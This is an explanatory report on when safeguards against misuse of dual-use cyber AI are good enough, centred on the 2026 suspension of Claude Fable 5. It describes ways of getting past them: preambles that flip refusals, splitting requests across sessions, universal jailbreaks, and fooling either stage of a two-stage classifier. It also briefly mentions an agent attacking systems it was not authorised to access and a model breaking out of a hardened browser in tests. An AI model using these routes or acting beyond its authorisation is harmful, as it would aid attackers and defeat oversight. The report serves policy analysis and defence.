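# When are safeguards against the misuse of dual-use AI good enough?

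## Dual-use cyber capabilities and the safeguards against their misuse

A dual-use cyber capability is an AI model's ability to do something that helps people both defend and attack computer systems. The standard example is finding flaws in software. Developers of the most capable models sell access to this ability and rely on safeguards to keep attackers from using it. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a user from getting harmful help from a model, such as refusal training, filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the model, monitoring, and account bans.

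Safeguards sometimes fail, and they also obstruct legitimate work, so somebody has to decide when they are good enough. Developers, governments, security professionals and legislators apply different standards. These differences became public in June 2026, when the US government learned of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

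### One task, two users

The owner of a program can ask a model to read the program's source code and list its vulnerabilities, meaning the flaws that would let an outsider steal data or take control. The owner can then patch them. An intruder who has obtained the same code can send the same request and use the list to break in.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security firm Irregular, shows how a few added words can turn a request to check code into a request to carry out an attack. Asking a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Asking it to find vulnerabilities contributes a little, since the answer identifies weak spots without explaining how to use them. If the user also asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw)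 for any vulnerability it finds, the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user then tells it to find exposed machines through the search engine Shodan and run the exploit against them, the model is being asked to do nearly the whole attack.

A proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw is real, falls between a list of flaws and an exploit. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for dual-use cyber requests, treats analysis, proof of concept and exploit separately and scores how much of an attacker's remaining effort each answer would save. It also counts refusals of legitimate requests as errors.

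Penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems, lawfully write exploits as part of their job. Anthropic classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and holds that whether it is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization. Neither can be determined from the code, and the model cannot check a user's claims about either.

The stated purpose of a request is a poor guide to whether a model should comply. Linder and colleagues wrote two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them and wipe the logs. The versions asked for identical actions but had different preambles. Three frontier models refused one version and complied with the other, so an attacker would only need to learn which preamble to avoid.

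*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that identical wording cannot by itself reveal a difference in hidden intent. Its user study asked people about seven requests written so that the intent does not show. For the request about bomb making, 66.3% of answers leaned towards refusal. For the one about a cyberattack, only 34.7% did, and 42.1% were neutral or unsure. This is weak evidence because the study used only one request per topic, but it suggests that human judges would also find the cyber cases hard to judge. The paper also found that a filter reading only the request could block many of the disguised ones, but it did not measure how many harmless requests the filter would block too.

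### The contrast with biology

Developers worry about both biological weapons and cyberattacks, but safeguards that suit one work badly for the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, limits biological misuse to severe, large-scale catastrophes, such as making and deploying a bioweapon, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Because this target is so narrow, a developer can refuse a wide range of requests around it and probably disrupt few people's daily work. Refusing an equally wide range in cybersecurity would disrupt the daily work of security professionals. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending one access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and these include only people whose identity it has verified.

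Linder and colleagues observe that the defensive value of dual-use cyber capabilities is spread across many ordinary users, while a few highly capable attackers account for much of the risk. Blocking a type of request therefore hinders many people slightly, but failing to stop a single attacker may cause great harm.

Another option in biology is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and their safeguards, examined this in October 2026 for protein models whose parameters anyone can download. It found that filtering the training data was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further. Dangerous knowledge cannot be removed as cleanly in cybersecurity. Attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge, so a model that did not understand how intruders exploit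 a flaw would be worse at repairing it. Cybersecurity also touches almost every field, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) points out, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough on its own.

The contrast is one of degree and may be shrinking. Some specialized biological tools are available only through licences or trusted-user programmes, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers and open-source software.

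### What models could do by September 2026

For years these questions mattered less because models were poor hackers. AISI reports that two years before its spring 2026 tests, the best models could barely finish beginner-level cyber tasks. To measure sustained attacks, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model averaged 16.

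A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, from later in its training. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from the earlier checkpoint.

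These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it already had network access when the tests began. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Sources disagree about how surprising the results were. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new one. The Frontier Model Forum maintains that current cyber capabilities follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. The disagreement makes little difference to judging safeguards, because on either view the capabilities they guard grow within months.

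In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the top cyber level in its risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. An outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was more reserved, finding a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two reports may use "hardened" differently, since the industry has no agreed definition of the term.

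All of these are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. It takes a separate safeguard evaluation to measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get that help with the safeguards on.

### One request and the layers it meets

A customer using a model that runs on its developer's servers might paste in a codebase and ask the model to find the vulnerabilities and write a working exploit for each.

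The first safeguard is refusal training, which teaches models to decline clear abuse while still helping with education and defence. The model responds to what the user wrote, so a user who falsely claims to be running an authorized test may get past this safeguard. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and it may also succeed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, leaving other safeguards to stop the remaining 8.5%.

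Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check both requests and answers, and block those they classify as dangerous. The request for exploits would probably trigger one. The developer may then withhold the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Because classifiers miss some harmful requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more attackers but also more defenders.

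An attacker can split a suspicious request into parts that each look routine, asking for a list of flaws one day, an explanation of one flaw the next and a piece of test code the week after. A safeguard that checks each prompt separately can pass them all. Linder and colleagues cite a real case, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

Access control makes the outcome depend on who is asking. Under verified access, a developer may provide an exploit to a penetration tester whose identity and purpose it has checked, but refuse it to an anonymous customer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that this can get both cases right, whereas a filter on content alone necessarily gets one of them wrong. Linder and colleagues are more cautious and expect a better balance but not an end to the risk. Their view seems sounder, since verifying someone's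 identity at sign-up cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Proving identity online is also a problem that Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, dated back 30 years in a discussion that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*.

Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it may catch an attacker who splits the work among them. This requires keeping records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, at some commercial cost, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Much of the analysis happens after the model has answered, so it can cut a campaign short but cannot take back an exploit the attacker has already saved.

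The last safeguard is the account ban. OpenAI uses both automated and human review to decide on bans, and considers severity and repeat behaviour. A banned user can try again under another name or switch to an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove because anyone can download its parameters.

Developers call the combination of safeguards defence in depth. An attacker must defeat every layer, so no single layer has to be perfect. If three layers each independently missed one in ten harmful requests, one in a thousand would get through. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because a request that passes for a routine audit may get past the model, the classifier and the monitor for the same reason. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) does not prescribe an ideal combination and acknowledges that many of the measures need further research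 to show that they work.

### What a bypass unlocks and what it adds

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in their test.

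The field uses "uplift" to mean what a model adds to a user's ability to do harm, beyond a baseline of existing tools and models. Breadth alone does not show how large this gain is. The most direct way to measure it is a controlled trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, a search engine. Developers' frameworks commonly set their thresholds at "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Forum concedes that these terms are ambiguous and that each company has to interpret them for itself.

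The baseline also rises as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Every scanner detects it now, so the same jailbreak would add nothing. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, which gives an idea of how quickly the uplift from a new model can become part of the baseline.

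Residual risk is the danger that remains with all the safeguards in place. OpenAI accepts that no system can guarantee complete prevention without severely hurting defensive uses. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the same discussion as Knake that attackers "only have to win once". A high average rate of blocked requests is therefore little reassurance if the rare request that gets through enables severe harm.

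Misuse by people is also distinct from unauthorized action by a model, such as an agent attacking a system it was not told to access. OpenAI treats the two as separate routes to harm. Some measures address both, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that Astra's safeguards may misclassify legitimate activity as either. Evidence that a model is protected against misuse does not necessarily show that it will avoid unauthorized action, because a model that resists jailbreaks may still overstep its instructions. The argument over Fable 5 was about misuse by people.

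When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should prompt them to act. The same jailbreak can look serious compared with a world without the model, but trivial compared with the best free alternative. The developer holds much of the evidence and also has a product to sell. A claim that safeguards are good enough therefore raises the questions of what they are being compared with, who provides the evidence, and who judges whether they are sufficient.

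## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the US government's case for it

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organizations Anthropic's most capable models for defensive work. By Friday night, Anthropic had switched off both versions for every customer because the US Commerce Department had placed them under export controls.

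Most of what the public knows about those days comes from Anthropic, anonymous officials, and unnamed people close to Anthropic or Amazon. All of them had a stake in how the episode looked.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration and the UK's AISI had also reviewed the model.

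Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

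Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that it happened almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and also told him that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

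A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Cai and Haslett a different explanation, saying that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios does not name them, so it is hard to know whether they had found their own bypasses or were passing on Amazon's.

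By Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others were meeting about the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". In three calls, officials then urged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to withdraw Fable 5 and work with the government on the vulnerabilities. He answered that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

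The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, by Anthropic's account. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

### How an export licence shut the models down for everyone

Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

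Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. BIS can send a letter without first writing a general rule or getting formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

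The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. Suppose a Brazilian engineer works in Seattle on a temporary visa. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving controlled technology, Anthropic needs a licence before it lets her use the model, even if she and the servers are in the same city. The same applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

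Lutnick's order took effect at once. It did not require Anthropic to stop serving US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could not serve Americans without also serving foreigners, which might violate the order, so it disabled both models for all users.

This made the letter an odd remedy for a jailbreak. Under the letter, an American criminal who knew the bypass could have kept using Fable 5, but a Canadian hospital patching its own software could not. The letter worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

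The legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes an unprecedented use of export control law, which Lutnick extended from transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the main difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The standard case is handing over source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code, architecture or weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training). BIS itself explained in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

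Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because the rules already cover a similar case. With much effort, skilled engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not count sharing that version as a deemed export.

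The provision Lutnick cited also fits poorly. It concerns military-intelligence uses by users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreign nationals of every country and did not say which such uses the models would serve. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked him on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this statute requires. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

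Commerce had few better legal tools. It could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 BIS had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Export law governs who receives a technology, where, and for what use. It contains no test of how well a safeguard works, so Lutnick could use it to stop Fable 5 without deciding how strong the model's safeguards had to be.

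### An ultimatum or a last resort

Both sides say they talked on Friday and that Amodei did not agree to withdraw the model, but they disagree about whether the government asked him to or ordered him to.

A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate. After that quote was published, a person close to Anthropic denied that the White House had begged or even asked. According to this person, the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the White House called with this demand at 1 pm.

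The reported times partly reconcile the two stories. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, but the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. If both times are right, the officials let the deadline pass by nearly three hours, so there was time that afternoon for both an ultimatum and hours of argument. The accounts still conflict in part, because an official told Axios that the talks began early on Friday, whereas the person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that the administration first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. The same person said that Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

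The sides also disagree about whether the threat was new. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post story, traces the threat to an earlier quarrel over who could use Mythos. Two White House officials said the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations due to receive access. The company later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and took days to identify them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA then pushed for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution.

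A person close to Anthropic said the company had not withheld the name and had quickly revoked the firm's access. The person also said Anthropic first heard a threat of export controls on the Friday of the shutdown, but the White House told Axios it had made the threat weeks earlier (*They screwed us*, 2026).

Lutnick restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards only on Fable 5. Their jailbreak was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given fewer safeguards and supplied only to selected partners. The earlier quarrel helps to explain why Mythos 5 was included. The suspension therefore seems to have responded to concerns about both the bypass in the public model and who held the restricted one.

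Some observers suspected a third motive, the administration's earlier feud with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the past feuds had nothing to do with the export controls. Sacks has long criticized Anthropic, so his denial is not conclusive, but the published accounts contain no direct evidence against it.

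### The government's argument

Officials made parts of their case in a long post by Sacks on X, in anonymous briefings and later in testimony to Congress. Together, these parts form a serious argument.

The government's case begins with what Anthropic had said about its own product. When the company announced Mythos in April, it limited access because it said the model could wreak havoc in the wrong hands. Herrera and Nolan write that the company repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. A government that takes these statements at face value has to regard the model without its safeguards as a danger to the country.

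Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. Only those safeguards keep ordinary customers from using the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell. Anthropic had assured the government that the safeguards were strong, but Amazon's researchers got past them within about two days of the release.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had produced only minor results. Sacks did not accept that the bypass was simple or that it wasn't serious. The best reason for his view, though no official seems to have stated it, is that a demonstration shows only the minimum a bypass can do. Researchers who want to prove that a safeguard fails can stop once they have proved it, but an attacker with the same technique would look for the most damaging thing the model would do. On the Friday afternoon, nobody in the government could be sure how much more the bypass could do.

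Waiting was also riskier than acting quickly, because the government could restore access to Fable 5 within days but could not undo an attack carried out in the meantime. Anthropic itself said the model reached hundreds of millions of people, any of whom might have found the same method while the company was still discussing whether it mattered.

According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that the administration had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model. In the post, Sacks called the fix a "reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and said the refusal was at odds with Anthropic's reputation as a company devoted to safety. He also wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible.

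Several officials complained less about the bypass than about how the company responded to it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that the main issue was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On the Friday morning, officials had asked Anthropic to send technical experts to Washington, and the experts did not arrive until Sunday night. Anthropic says that its senior technical staff met officials by video throughout the weekend.

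### Where the argument falls short

The government explained why a bypass of Fable 5 deserved urgent attention, but not what kind of bypass justifies suspending a model. Lutnick's letter contained no threshold. The four House members asked him for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind his decision, and for the criteria for reversing it. On 3 August, more than a month after Fable 5 had returned, five senators were still asking how the administration would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks" and fixable vulnerabilities from capabilities that create an unacceptable risk (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

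If any bypass of a model's safeguards is enough to justify suspending it, every current model could be suspended. Anthropic made this objection on the night of the shutdown, writing that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from other models supports it. For instance, AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. That is a far broader failure than the one Amazon is known to have reported, but the administration had no intention of acting against other companies' models.

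An administration official explained the difference to Axios by saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any model at that level or above, the official said, would have to go through the administration, which would make sure that the government's own national security systems were hardened enough. This is the closest any official came to naming a threshold, and it makes the position more reasonable, since a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous.

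But it is unclear which models meet the "Mythos level" bar. In AISI's simulated corporate network, GPT-5.5 completed the full attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, though less often than a later version. One simulation cannot show that two models are equally dangerous, but this result does show that developers need a definition of "Mythos level" to know whether their models meet the bar. The bar also determines only which models the government will examine, not how well their safeguards must perform.

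A single bypass is also weaker evidence than it seems that the safeguards failed as a whole. Anthropic's classifiers cover a safety margin of probably harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and the company maintains that Amazon's technique reached no further than that margin. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, likewise thought that the researchers had asked what defenders normally ask. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could do the same things. If all this is right, the bypass revealed little about how well the safeguards block the most harmful requests.

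The officials had some reason not to rely on this reassurance that Friday. It came from the company whose product was at stake and from an outside expert the company had chosen, and checking it would take time. That uncertainty was a good reason for a short pause while government evaluators tried the technique themselves, but not for an open-ended licence requirement. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but not why Anthropic needed one or what would end the requirement.

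It is also unclear what evaluation the government had done before it acted. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked in July about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision was based on an assessment of how risky it was to let the model spread. But in further answers reported by S&P Global, he said that BIS had not made such assessments and that they were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The White House official who spoke to Cai and Haslett had mentioned the NSA. Neither he nor Kessler described a test. By most accounts, less than a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so any new examination of Amazon's technique must have been quick.

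The suspension did harm beyond Anthropic's lost sales. The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but argued that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access to an American model will plan around the uncertainty, possibly by switching to cheaper Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order. A share price is weak evidence of what customers did, but the concern is reasonable because the government counts the harm that a pause might prevent and assumes that the pause itself does almost none.

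### The terms on which the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. The letter cleared the model for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it.

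The government released the less protected version before the more protected one, which makes sense if controlling who uses a model can substitute for controlling what it will answer. Lutnick had approved a list of recipients, set out in an annex, and his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach someone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He also noted, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

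The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed giving access to more of Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

The changes to Fable 5 are known mainly from Anthropic's own announcement. The company had trained a new safety classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model might give information too general to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

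The 99% figure covers one technique that Amazon reported. It does not measure how Fable 5 responds to other techniques, or to variations that attackers develop after studying the new classifier. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts the figure is based on or how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies blocking those requests.

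Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick restricted it, which would be the most important evidence in the case. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, without details of what the testers tried or how often they succeeded. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Lutnick's remark about "appropriate safeguards" is no substitute for CAISI's own account, because it concerned trusted partners using Mythos 5, not the public using Fable 5.

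In the same announcement, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
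- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. The announcement gives no deadlines or penalties, and the first two commitments depend on what counts as a "material" advance or a "significant" jailbreak.

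During the suspension, an official told the Washington Post that the administration would lift the controls once it was convinced that Anthropic had accounted for everyone who received Mythos and had strengthened Fable 5 to prevent jailbreaks. The approved list partly met the first condition. Anthropic did not strictly meet the second, because it blocked one technique and said openly, on the day the controls ended, that it expected people to find more. The government let the model return anyway, so by 30 June its officials were accepting some residual risk, whatever they had argued on 12 June.

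The change in Anthropic's conduct best matches their complaints. The company had treated the report as a misunderstanding, and it now promised to investigate such reports quickly and notify the government. A rule that developers must respond promptly to a credible bypass would be easier to defend than a rule against all bypasses, and developers could actually comply with it. But the administration did not publish such a rule with the settlement, so a company in Anthropic's position would still not know how quickly it had to act or whether a partial fix would be enough.

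Other developers were already adjusting. On the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for its first users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. A person familiar with the matter had described the June order to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies only to share their models voluntarily before release. In July, when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

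## The developers' standard: layered safeguards and an accepted remaining risk

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its safeguards stop every attempt at misuse. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it said that people would find more jailbreaks. Both companies consider a model fit for release when harmful help is hard enough to get, and the developer likely enough to notice attempts to get it, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

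### Why developers accept some jailbreaks

Developers compare jailbreaks to flaws in ordinary software. All programs have vulnerabilities, but companies still sell software and fix the flaws as people find them. Anthropic makes this comparison but concedes that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. It thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

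If some jailbreaks will always exist, safeguards should be judged by how much harm an attacker can do with one before the developer blocks it. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Whether a developer can do this depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find, how many tasks it unblocks, and how soon the developer notices it.

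Suppose a criminal group spends five days developing a jailbreak, and the developer blocks it two days after the group first uses it. If the jailbreak is universal, the group has two days in which the model will help with every stage of an attack. If it is narrow and gets the model to help with only one kind of exploit, the group needs a new jailbreak for the next stage and risks detection again. Developers will therefore release a model even if they expect it to have narrow jailbreaks.

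This reasoning works best for attacks that need the model's help many times. It works less well when the attacker needs only one answer, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software, because the attacker still has that answer after the developer has fixed the gap in its safeguards. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks partly allows for this, since assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single sufficiently dangerous output.

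### When layers multiply and when they do not

Developers think imperfect safeguards can be good enough mainly because of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. In June 2026, for example, an AI researcher posted what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue despite its own refusals, a weakness of nearly all large language models. The safety classifiers run separately from the model, so bypassing its refusals does not disable them. On Anthropic's account, the researcher had defeated one layer and the others remained in place.

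Adding a safeguard does not always add a layer in this sense. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. That model decides whether to block the conversation, based partly on the probe's result. If the probe flags nothing, the second stage never examines the exchange.

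An attacker therefore gets through by fooling either stage. In a hypothetical example where the probe missed 5% of harmful requests and the second stage wrongly cleared 5% of the rest, almost 10% would get through. Two independent safeguards with the same error rates would let through only 0.25% if each could block a request alone. The two-stage design probably blocks fewer harmless requests, because the second stage can clear those that the probe flagged by mistake. Error rates multiply only across safeguards that can each stop an attack without the others, such as the model's refusals, the classifiers as a whole, and the monitoring of accounts.

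Monitoring depends on Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which covers all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic has promised to log every time an employee looks at the records, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on them. An attacker could presumably spread a campaign over several months, so that reviewers never have records of all of it at once.

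### What Fable 5's classifiers block

A day after the model returned, Anthropic explained in more detail which requests its classifiers should stop. It sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
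| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches | Allow, apart from occasional mistaken blocks |

Anthropic prohibits requests that help attackers far more than defenders, or that could do extreme harm, even though some have legitimate uses. For example, security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks help with this because evasion is also common in real attacks.

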